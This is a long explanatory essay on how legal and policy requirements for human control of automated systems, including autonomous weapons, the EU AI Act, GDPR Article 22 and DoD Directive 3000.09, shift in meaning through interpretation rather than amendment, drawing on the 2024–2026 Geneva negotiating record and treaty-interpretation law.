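# How requirements for human control and oversight change meaning without being amended

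## The standards and how their meaning can change without amendment

Many laws, draft treaties and military directives require a human to control, judge or oversee what an automated system does. Most do not specify what that person must do. Courts, regulators and armed forces decide this later, and their interpretation can change while the text stays the same.

Suppose a benefits agency has a rule that a human must decide every refusal. A computer system proposes twelve refusals an hour, and a caseworker spends five minutes on each. The agency then buys a faster system, which proposes 1,200 refusals an hour and displays them in batches of a hundred. The wording of the rule stays the same, and the caseworker still makes twelve five-minute decisions an hour, but each decision now covers a hundred people, which leaves three seconds per person.

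A formal amendment changes a text through an established procedure, while a reinterpretation changes what people take the text to require and leaves the wording alone. The agency's case is hard to classify as either a reinterpretation or no change at all. Its managers may have adopted a new reading, under which approving a batch counts as deciding. Or they may have kept an old reading, under which a caseworker's approval is a decision, and applied it to a system that nobody had in mind when the rule was written.

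A human-control standard is any legal or policy text that requires human control, judgment, oversight or involvement in a decision. These texts differ greatly in legal force.

### The main phrases and their legal force

Meaningful human control is probably the best known of the phrases and the weakest in law. No weapons treaty yet contains it. The British group Article 36 brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and by May 2014 it was a term of art at UN talks in Geneva, as Masoud Zamani recounts in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus.

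The negotiators have meanwhile tried other wording. The running draft used by their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), has the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report offers elements for a possible instrument and is not binding. A legal commentary on it in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

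US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It binds the department's own organisations, from the military services to the combatant commands. It is internal policy, so the department can replace it without going to Congress.

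Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to build them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily) and override or stop the system. As an EU regulation, the Act is directly binding in every member state, although its duties take effect in stages.

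Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which dates from 2016 and has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent, and it does not require human control in general. A solely automated decision is one made without real human involvement, so whether the article applies depends largely on how much a person must do for a decision to no longer count as solely automated. Individuals can rely on the article in court, and regulators can fine those who breach it.

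The Geneva talks alone have produced many more candidates. Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022) reproduces a table from the expert group's 2018 report that sorts the proposed wordings into columns of four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (including "supervision", "validation" and "judgment"). Combining one entry from each column gives 192 possible phrases. Kakko thinks the choice matters little, because every version refers to the role of the human. The United States evidently thinks at least the noun matters, since the Lieber Institute's post quotes its objection that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties.

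### Open texture

All these phrases contain open-textured terms. Such terms have clear and unclear cases, and their definitions do not settle how to use them in cases nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, with gold as one of his examples. Chemists can define gold exactly, but if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off an unknown kind of radiation, neither the definition nor past usage would settle whether to call it gold.

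Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "tall" are vague, but people can remove vagueness by drawing a line. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture can't be removed this way because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. The same distinction applies to human-control standards. "Appropriate" is vague, and a drafter could replace it with a number of minutes per case. "Decide" and "operator" look precise, but it may still be unclear how they apply to a new kind of system.

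New technology often exposes gaps of this sort in ordinary words. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. When medicine separated the two roles, the meaning of the word did not settle which woman was the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts attribute this to a presupposition that stopped holding, and "decide" seems to rest on a similar one. When legislators wrote that an official must decide a case, they could assume that a human, either the official or a subordinate, had read the file and weighed it. Software can now do both and leave the official only to sign. The meaning of "decide" does not settle which of these tasks a human must still do.

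Lawyers' standard illustration comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes count. Hart called the clear cases a core of settled meaning and the rest a penumbra. He argued that deduction cannot decide a case in the penumbra, so someone has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

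Hart went further in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he traced the problem to two handicaps of lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they therefore have no settled aim for the combinations they did not foresee. A council that bans cars for the sake of quiet has not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's wish to drive an electric toy car along the path. Rules of interpretation help only so far, because they too are written in general words that need interpreting. When an official rules on the toy car, the ruling makes the council's aim more definite.

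If a standard's original text left a case open, the first person to settle it has filled a gap, because there was no earlier answer to depart from. This complicates any charge that someone has changed the standard's meaning.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. His counterexample was a military truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but a judge who considers the rule's purpose may well allow it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as using the example to insist that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

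The same dispute arises over human-control standards. Kakko describes a person in front of a screen whose whole job is to press "yes" or "no" when a machine suggests an action. A reader who sides with Fuller would first ask why anyone wanted a human there. If the purpose was to get independent judgment, this arrangement may fail the standard "a human must decide", even though it seems to fall within the core of those words because a human pressed the button. Kakko says the button gives human control but not meaningful human control.

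### Rules, standards and the attraction of vague words

Legal theorists also use "standard" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a rule. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. "An official must spend at least two minutes on each file" would be a rule about human control, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard.

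Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard, and the weapons debate supports this distinction. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General drew six elements of meaningful human control from states' submissions. Some resemble parts of a rule, such as the ability to limit targets, to restrict the duration and area of use, and to deactivate the system. But another is the ability to exercise judgment to the extent that international humanitarian law requires. Zamani objects that this leaves it unclear whether the existing law of armed conflict fixes that extent or whether states would have to write new law. The list adds detail but leaves the hardest part of the requirement to be decided outside the text.

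Hart described two ways of giving a standard its content. A legislature can require a "safe system" of work and leave an agency to specify what that means for each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Or it can require people to take reasonable care, let them judge what is reasonable, and leave courts to correct them afterwards. In both cases, someone other than the drafter decides what the standard requires in practice, and can usually change it later.

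Drafters know this and still choose open wording, partly because they could not agree on anything more exact. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva expert group, presented its report to the treaty's members in September 2026, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He told them that delegations had looked for formulations that could bring different approaches together, and that the result was no one's preferred outcome. The differences remained. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves the specific forms and methods of human control, while Austria warned against a multitude of national interpretations. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not demand constant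 direct control of a weapon. A declaration like Turkey's is an interpretive statement, in which a party that adopts or joins a text sets out how it understands the words. None of the three governments had blocked the report. More exact wording would probably have led at least one of them to object, and under the consensus rule a single objection would have been enough to block it.

The other reason is that drafters cannot describe machines that do not exist yet. In den Bosch said that the group's characterisation of autonomous weapons was meant to last. The United States argues that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. Hart wrote that lawmakers who fix the meaning of their terms gain predictability, but settle "in the dark" questions that people can only answer sensibly once a real case arises.

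### Five routes of change

Once a human-control standard is in force, its practical meaning can move in at least five ways.

1. A court rules on the words. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if a lender draws strongly on it in refusing a loan.
2. An authority issues guidance. European data protection authorities, in guidelines they revised in 2018, expected a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, a condition that Article 22 does not spell out.
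3. Practice settles. Kakko notes that the crews of missile defence and radar systems already work much like the person with the yes-or-no button, and if states go on accepting this as human control, the phrase may come to mean it.
4. Officials redefine a nearby term. Directive 3000.09 spares "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, from a senior review, so if the Pentagon began to count every tank of a given model as one "specific target group", a weapon that hunted such tanks on its own could escape that review while the sentence on human judgment stayed as it was.
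5. The facts change and empty an unchanged reading. At the benefits agency, "a caseworker's approval is a decision" may have been the accepted reading all along, and it guaranteed five minutes of attention to each person until the faster system arrived.

These routes leave different traces. A judgment has a date and published reasons, and guidance usually has a version number. A reader can find a new definition by comparing two editions of a document, provided they look beyond the sentence they care about. Practice is harder to identify, although what the parties do in applying a treaty, known as their subsequent practice, can count as evidence of its meaning. A change in the facts may leave no legal document. In the agency's case, the evidence would be a purchase order and the system's logs.

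A standard's meaning can become stricter as easily as it can become looser. The credit-score ruling and the data protection guidelines both made it harder to pass off a machine's output as a human decision. The duty of due care, Hart's example of a shifting standard, also grew more demanding. Stopping, looking and listening is still a typical example of care where there is traffic, but the law now expects many other precautions too. "Effectively oversee" could also become stricter. If most reviewers eventually have screens that show the evidence behind each proposal, a court may decide that a reviewer without one is not overseeing effectively, even though working without one was acceptable a few years earlier. A judge could also read "a human must decide every refusal" to forbid approval in batches. The benefits agency would then need a hundred caseworkers to spend five minutes on each of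 its 1,200 cases an hour, even though the rule had not been amended.

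## Finding what a standard required when it was adopted

Whether the benefits agency's batches broke its rule depends on what the rule required when the agency adopted it. A standard's baseline meaning is what people understood it to require at its adoption, as far as the evidence shows. Often the evidence settles only one or two points. The term "meaningful human control" probably never had an agreed meaning.

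### A procedure

The text and its definitions are the first source to check, because a narrow definition can exempt a whole class of systems from a strict requirement. The drafting record comes next, including earlier drafts, rejected proposals and the reasons people gave for changes, followed by the statements parties made at adoption. The last source is practice at the time, including how people ran the systems they already had and whether anyone expected the new standard to stop them. Practice ranks last because it is only indirect evidence of what people thought they had to do.

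A reader should extract the same five facts from each source: who must act, what that person decides, when they decide it, what information they need, and whether they have the power to refuse. Suppose a memo from the year of the agency's rule describes a caseworker who decides on a refusal before the letter goes out, has the claimant's file open, and can grant the claim instead. The rule's words, "a human must decide every refusal", do not mention a file. But if the memo and the office's habits both show that caseworkers used one, a caseworker who approves a hundred names on a screen lacks the information the baseline requires, even though the actor, the decision and the timing are unchanged.

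Some of the five entries will stay blank. The blanks are worth recording too, because they mark the gaps left for later interpreters.

### What meaningful human control meant to its authors

Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff, a researcher who began working with him the following year, recounts its history in *Magnifying human confusion*, a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Moyes asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", which included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who planned and carried out the attack. These requirements answer most of the five questions. They don't include the power to refuse, though an operator who has to take a positive action can presumably decline to take it.

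According to Roff, Article 36 then held back on the details, and Moyes privately called "meaningful human control" a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. These are one colleague's recollections of private remarks, but Article 36's own publications are fairly consistent with them. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) uses the phrase as a "placeholder" and accepts that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful". The paper suggests questions for officials who review new weapons, such as whether a commander can deactivate a system or change its parameters once it is running, but it does not specify which answers a weapon would need to pass.

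The fullest early account came from Moyes and Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva delegates in April 2016. They began with two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second was that someone who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then listed four elements:

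- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The premise about the button is the firmest evidence in this record. It rules out token review, in which a human approves an action without the time, information or power to change the outcome. Anyone who says Kakko's yes-or-no operator exercises meaningful human control is therefore not using the phrase as its authors meant it.

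The four elements are less strict than they seem. Intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Roff and Moyes also observed that human control over weapons already had limits, and left open how far those limits should shape expectations for the future.

Roff and Moyes argued that a human must apply legal judgment to each attack, at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not move on to another attack unless a human orders it to. A general's approval of the whole operation would not be enough. But they conceded that nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms. An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and it is unclear how near each other these must be or how long the attack may last. They feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the word "attack", and hoped that a requirement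 of meaningful human control would keep its meaning fixed. This seems optimistic, since the requirement is itself defined per attack. If "attack" came to cover a week of strikes across a province, one human judgment a week would satisfy the requirement without any change to its wording.

Later in 2016 Roff compared "meaningful human control" with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and concluded that the two mean essentially the same thing. Like Roff and Moyes, the US *Law of War Manual* places the duties of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality on persons, not weapons. American doctrine also already includes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. Roff added that meaningful human control had always been about processes and rules rather than physical control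 of a weapon.

The argument works for who bears the duty but less well for timing, because the American phrase has no counterpart to the attack-by-attack rule. A commander who sets a weapon's limits at the start of a long operation might exercise an appropriate level of judgment and still fail the 2016 test. The US government's objection to the word "control" also counts against the argument.

No treaty underlies the phrase "meaningful human control", so strictly speaking it has no baseline, only a proposal and its authors' commentary. The phrase is still in use, and on 18 November 2026 the ICRC urged states to preserve meaningful human control in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

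### The Geneva wording, 2024 to 2026

The Geneva expert group adopted a text after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states bargained over the wording before they knew whether it would bind them.

The key phrase changed several times. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the rolling text of 8 November 2024 treated "human control and judgement" as essential. In 2025 this became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, delegates were still debating what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Mei Ching Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists how to ensure human control among the main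 disagreements left after that session.

The GGE on LAWS nevertheless reached provisional consensus on the phrase in its rolling text of 18 December 2025. The text makes such judgement and control necessary for compliance with international law and lists measures by which states "should" ensure it. A human should assess the legal obligations. The people responsible for a weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Finally, someone should be able to deactivate it in good time "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A weapon that no human can deactivate would therefore still meet the last measure if it could destroy or disable itself.

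The draft report of July 2026 kept the phrase "human judgement and control". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states not to lose the detail of the accompanying measures. During the final session, which opened on 31 August, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgment" instead. His proposal moved context into a separate paragraph and added that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with humanitarian law.

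Swapping the nouns restored the 2024 order, but placing "human" before only "judgment" was new. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate in a transcript that was produced by speech-recognition software and has no official status.

Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest ongoing human control of a running system. In Israel's view, humans can also exercise judgment through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom gave a different reason, arguing that human judgment in applying the law matters most because states control their armed forces and equipment in many ways, and human mechanisms are only one part of this.

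Panama and Canada both preferred the original phrase but were willing to accept the new one. Panama, which saw human control as necessary for deciding who is legally responsible when a weapon's use breaks the law, would accept it with an Irish amendment. Canada would accept it if the sentence about humans determining compliance stayed. But Canada did not regard the listed measures as cumulative obligations, a position close to Israel's. A state's preference about the phrase therefore does not reliably show how much it thought the phrase required.

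Pakistan made the sharpest case against the new wording, arguing that because "human" was attached only to "judgment", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Bonnie Docherty had asked for "human" to qualify both "judgment" and "control" in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Pakistan and Norway also disliked the phrase "provided they determine". Norway thought it implied that a determination before activation is always enough, whereas the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Israel objected to the phrase for the opposite reason, fearing it would require a human determination for each specific use.

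Ireland suggested that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which it called contrary to the idea of autonomy and impossible in practice. An air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the Irish wording meant only that, if the law requires a judgment at some point, a person must be able to apply it to the system at that point.

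The Red Cross did not ask for constant control either. It told the group that humanitarian law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. It regarded this as existing law and insisted that all the listed measures were compulsory, even if their details varied.

The five questions show how far the early proposals and the Geneva drafts had moved apart.

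| | Moyes's 2013 formula | Roff and Moyes, 2016 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Draft under debate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An operator | A commander at the tactical level | A human in a responsible chain of command | Human beings, acting directly or indirectly |
| Decision | To carry out an individual attack | Whether that attack is lawful and worth its risks | Whether use and effects comply with the law | Whether use will comply with the law |
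| Timing | At each attack | Before each attack, while the information is still relevant | Across the life cycle | Before the attack; states disputed whether also during it |
| Information | Adequate context | The aim, the technology and the context | Anticipated effects, and the system's capabilities and limits | Anticipated effects and context |
| Power to refuse or stop | Implied by the need for a positive action | Timely intervention, not necessarily by a human | Deactivation, or a self-deactivation mechanism | Deactivation, on a list that some states called optional |

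### The report of September 2026

The authoritative wording is in the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The UN's disarmament office lists it alongside drafts from 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). Anyone who later alleges a reinterpretation should quote the final report, not a draft, because states made large changes at the end. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

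Statements from around the time of adoption indicate that the new phrase remained in the text. Turkey referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text a few hours before the group adopted it. Ambassador In den Bosch used the same words when presenting the report the following week, although the United Nations transcript first gives them as "controlling human judgment", an obvious transcription error that, read literally, reverses the requirement.

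Summaries by participants can mislead too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as affirming the need for "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back in front of "control". Human Rights Watch also wrote that states had narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone, but In den Bosch described it as "international law applicable in armed conflict". This difference may be substantive, because Norway had understood a similar American formula to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

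Sources differ even on the date. In den Bosch gives Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight but still officially end on the scheduled day.

The deletions are evidence of the baseline. Human Rights Watch lists references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among them. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology was the first element of human control that Roff and Moyes listed in 2016, so a reader cannot assume that the Geneva text includes what they meant by the term. The deletion of "design and development" is harder to interpret. It could mean that states refused duties at that stage, or that the text gives less support to the lifecycle reading,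 under which choices in design, testing and planning can satisfy a human-control standard.

### Understandings recorded before adoption

On the last day, in den Bosch reopened the formal session to record the understandings the group had worked from. They concerned paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons the whole text covers. According to the United Nations transcript, the paragraph classifies a system by what it "is capable of", not by its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

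Paragraph 25 also contains an exclusion that was not in the December text. A system falls outside the characterisation when the personnel behind an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair understood such a group to mean one that the personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it finds the members, the system still falls within the characterisation. In Geneva, a state therefore could not exempt a tank-hunting weapon from the rules by treating every tank of one model as a specific group, as the Pentagon might under its own directive.

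Another United Nations transcript, from the Tuesday of that week, shows what the understanding left unsettled. Norway thought the exclusion should cover one individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group located together, such as a convoy on a particular road, but not three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield. Israel held that once personnel have determined the specific target "or specific targets", a human has already made the critical judgment. The chair's definition could be read either way on the three combatants. States also disagreed over whether personnel must set the moment of engagement. China objected that they cannot do so for weapons triggered by the target, which have existed since the First World War, and that requiring it would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the text.

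When in den Bosch asked for comments on the recorded understandings, nobody contested them. Turkey made its own interpretive statement, which it had planned to deliver after adoption. It said that the references to control and human judgment set no new standard, and it made its consensus conditional on the text creating no new obligations. It read "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The chair agreed to Turkey's request to put the statement on the record.

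The two statements differ as evidence of meaning. In den Bosch described what the group as a whole had understood, and the delegations had a chance to object. Turkey spoke only for itself, so its statement is good evidence of what Turkey accepted but weak evidence of what others accepted. The legal weight of either statement depends on the rules of treaty interpretation.

### When the parties never agreed

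A group can agree on a phrase because its members read it differently. In that case, there may be no single original meaning to compare later readings with. If a critic accuses a state of changing the meaning of "control and human judgment", the state can reply that the phrase never had a single meaning. On the question of control after activation, that reply would be correct.

Two narrower charges remain possible. One is that a state has abandoned its own recorded reading. If Turkey one day argued that the phrase obliges its rivals to keep a human in constant direct control, its statement of September 2026 would be enough to show the change. The other is that a new reading falls outside all those put forward at adoption. The Geneva record is fairly useful for judging this because it shows limits on both sides. Israel, Singapore, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the Red Cross disagreed about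 much else, but none of them thought the text should demand constant direct human control, so requiring a live operator for every shot would be a new and stricter reading. At the other extreme, even Israel's proposed wording kept human judgment among the things that "are needed", so letting software make all the judgments would be a new and looser one. The view that a commander's decision at activation is enough lies between these limits, and a state that adopts it in 2030 will have chosen one of the rival readings of 2026.

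This method is less reliable because few delegations spoke on every clause, and some may have accepted the text without a view on how it applies to a given weapon. The record limits what a critic can prove, but it does not show that all 128 parties endorsed some reading within the range.

### The November 2026 mandate

The expert group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the group's elements and decide on further work. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the treaty's parties as supporting negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to such negotiations, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. The weaker mandate that states accepted instead requires consensus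 on any instrument. It leaves the experts to recommend whether an instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The September text may become part of the drafting record of a later instrument. If so, the later instrument's baseline will date from its own adoption, and the arguments of 2026 will help explain any wording it keeps. The meaning of that wording will also depend on the instrument's legal force. Turkey could describe every "must" in the September text as a restatement of existing duties while the text was not binding. In a binding protocol, "must" would ordinarily create a duty, so a state that still held Turkey's view would have good reason to restate it before joining.

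## Finding who may reinterpret it and where interpretation becomes amendment

The manager who bought the faster system, the benefits agency's lawyers and a tribunal hearing a claimant's appeal could each have a view on whether a caseworker "decides" a refusal by approving a batch. Whose view prevails depends on the kind of rule. If it is a statute, the tribunal can overrule the manager. If it is an office instruction from the agency's director, the director can settle the question by email, and a claimant may have nowhere to challenge the answer.

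A reader who suspects that a requirement has been reinterpreted needs to find out who had the authority to reinterpret it and how far they could go before a formal amendment became necessary.

### Who has the last word

| Text | Whose reading binds | Whose reading carries weight | Who can amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The parties acting together, or a court whose jurisdiction they accept | Individual parties and expert bodies | The parties, usually by a procedure in the treaty |
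| Statute | The courts | The agency that administers it | The legislature |
| EU regulation | The Court of Justice of the European Union | The European Commission and the regulators | The European Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal |
| Executive directive | The office that issued it | That office's lawyers and subordinates | The same office |

Courts usually give the binding reading of a statute, but the agency that applies it has to read it first. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), U.S. federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently, and the agency could later replace that reading with another reasonable one. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now work out the best reading themselves. They may still respect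 an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the statute and has held it ever since, but a new reading of an old human-control standard meets neither condition.

Agencies keep some discretion, however. The Court accepted that Congress can delegate it to them, and gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave flexibility. If Congress told an agency to ensure "appropriate" human review, judges would enforce the limits of that power and the agency would choose within them. *Loper Bright* also concerned only statutes. When an agency interprets its own regulation, courts still follow *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), and may defer if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable, considered and within its expertise.

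The Court of Justice has the final say on what an EU regulation such as the GDPR or the AI Act means. A national court that is unsure about a provision can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort generally must. Guidelines from the Commission or data protection authorities do not bind courts. A ruling normally applies from the day the regulation took effect, because it is treated as declaring what the text always meant. Legally, then, the credit-score ruling of December 2023 did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, even for a lender who had read the article differently since 2018.

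The Department of Defense wrote Directive 3000.09, and no outside body interprets it. The department itself decides what the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a given weapon. US courts rarely hear complaints that the military has misread its own internal policy. An officer who doubts a new reading can ask the department's lawyers, but they work for the people who issued the directive. The law of war still binds the department, however it interprets the directive.

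Congress is the main outside check. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, it required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of modifying the directive. Reinterpreting the directive without changing its text would probably not trigger that duty, so an official who expected Congress to object would have a reason to reinterpret it rather than amend it, even though amending it is easy.

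### Treaties and their many authors

The parties to a treaty also interpret a text they wrote, but none of them can do it alone. The main rules for interpreting treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Courts treat these rules as customary law, so the rules also apply to older treaties and to states that never joined the convention, such as the United States.

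Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any document that some of them made at that time and the others accepted as related to the treaty. The interpreter must also take into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, the drafting record is a supplementary source. An interpreter may use it to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

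If the Geneva text of September 2026 had been a treaty, the chair's uncontested understandings would have had a better claim to count as context when interpreting it than Turkey's declaration, which the other delegations did not endorse.

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise. It requires a state that proposes an amendment to a multilateral treaty to notify all the contracting states, each of which may take part in the negotiation. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions of the treaty can be in force at once. Article 41 lets some of the parties modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. They may also do so if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights and carry no extra burden, and the change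 does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

Suppose two allies belong to a treaty that requires human control over weapons. They could probably agree between themselves to keep a live operator on every strike. An agreement to drop human control in their joint operations would probably fail under Article 41, because the treaty also protects other parties' soldiers and civilians.

These articles contain no test for telling an interpretation from an amendment. An earlier draft of the convention would have made the distinction less important by allowing the parties to modify a treaty through practice alone, but states deleted that provision at the Vienna conference in 1968.

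### A river and the word "comercio"

The best-known modern ruling on how far the meaning of a treaty's words can change concerns the San Juan River. The river belongs to Nicaragua, but an 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". By the 2000s Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists there, and Nicaragua argued that the treaty did not cover this use.

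Nicaragua first argued that "objetos" meant goods, so Costa Rica could navigate only when carrying articles of trade. The International Court of Justice (2009) began by establishing the original meaning of the phrase, which it read as "for the purposes of commerce". It relied partly on the need for the sentence to make sense, and partly on English translations that both countries had submitted to US President Grover Cleveland when he arbitrated an earlier dispute over the treaty.

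Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "comercio" covered trade in goods but not services. The judges did not need to decide whether that was true. They reasoned that "commerce" is a generic term, that the parties must have known its meaning was likely to evolve, and that they had made the treaty perpetual. A court should therefore presume that the parties intended the word to carry its meaning at the time of application. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) quotes the lawyer Marko Milanovic's summary that it is the word's "2009, not its 1858, meaning that governs". Commerce now includes carrying passengers for money, so the tourist boats could stay. Costa Rica's police boats could not rely on the same right because their patrols were not commerce under either meaning.

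"Control", "judgment" and "driver" are generic terms too, and most treaties that might contain them have no end date, so a court could readily apply the same presumption to them. But this kind of dynamic interpretation follows changes in what a word means, not in what machines can do. A faster targeting system, for example, does not by itself change the ordinary meaning of "human judgment".

The presumption also depends on what the parties intended at the start. A drafter who wants a term to keep its original meaning can try to rebut the presumption by saying so.

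### Can practice amend a treaty?

In the same judgment, the Court mentioned a second route, by which the parties' later practice can depart from their original intent through tacit agreement. That comes close to amendment by conduct, which states had declined to include in the Vienna Convention.

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, was more cautious in its 2018 conclusions, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*. When parties act under a treaty or agree on how to apply it, the Commission presumes they intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it. It added that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized". The General Assembly took note of the conclusions in a resolution of the same title on 20 December 2018. The conclusions do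 not bind states, but they are the fullest official guide to the subject.

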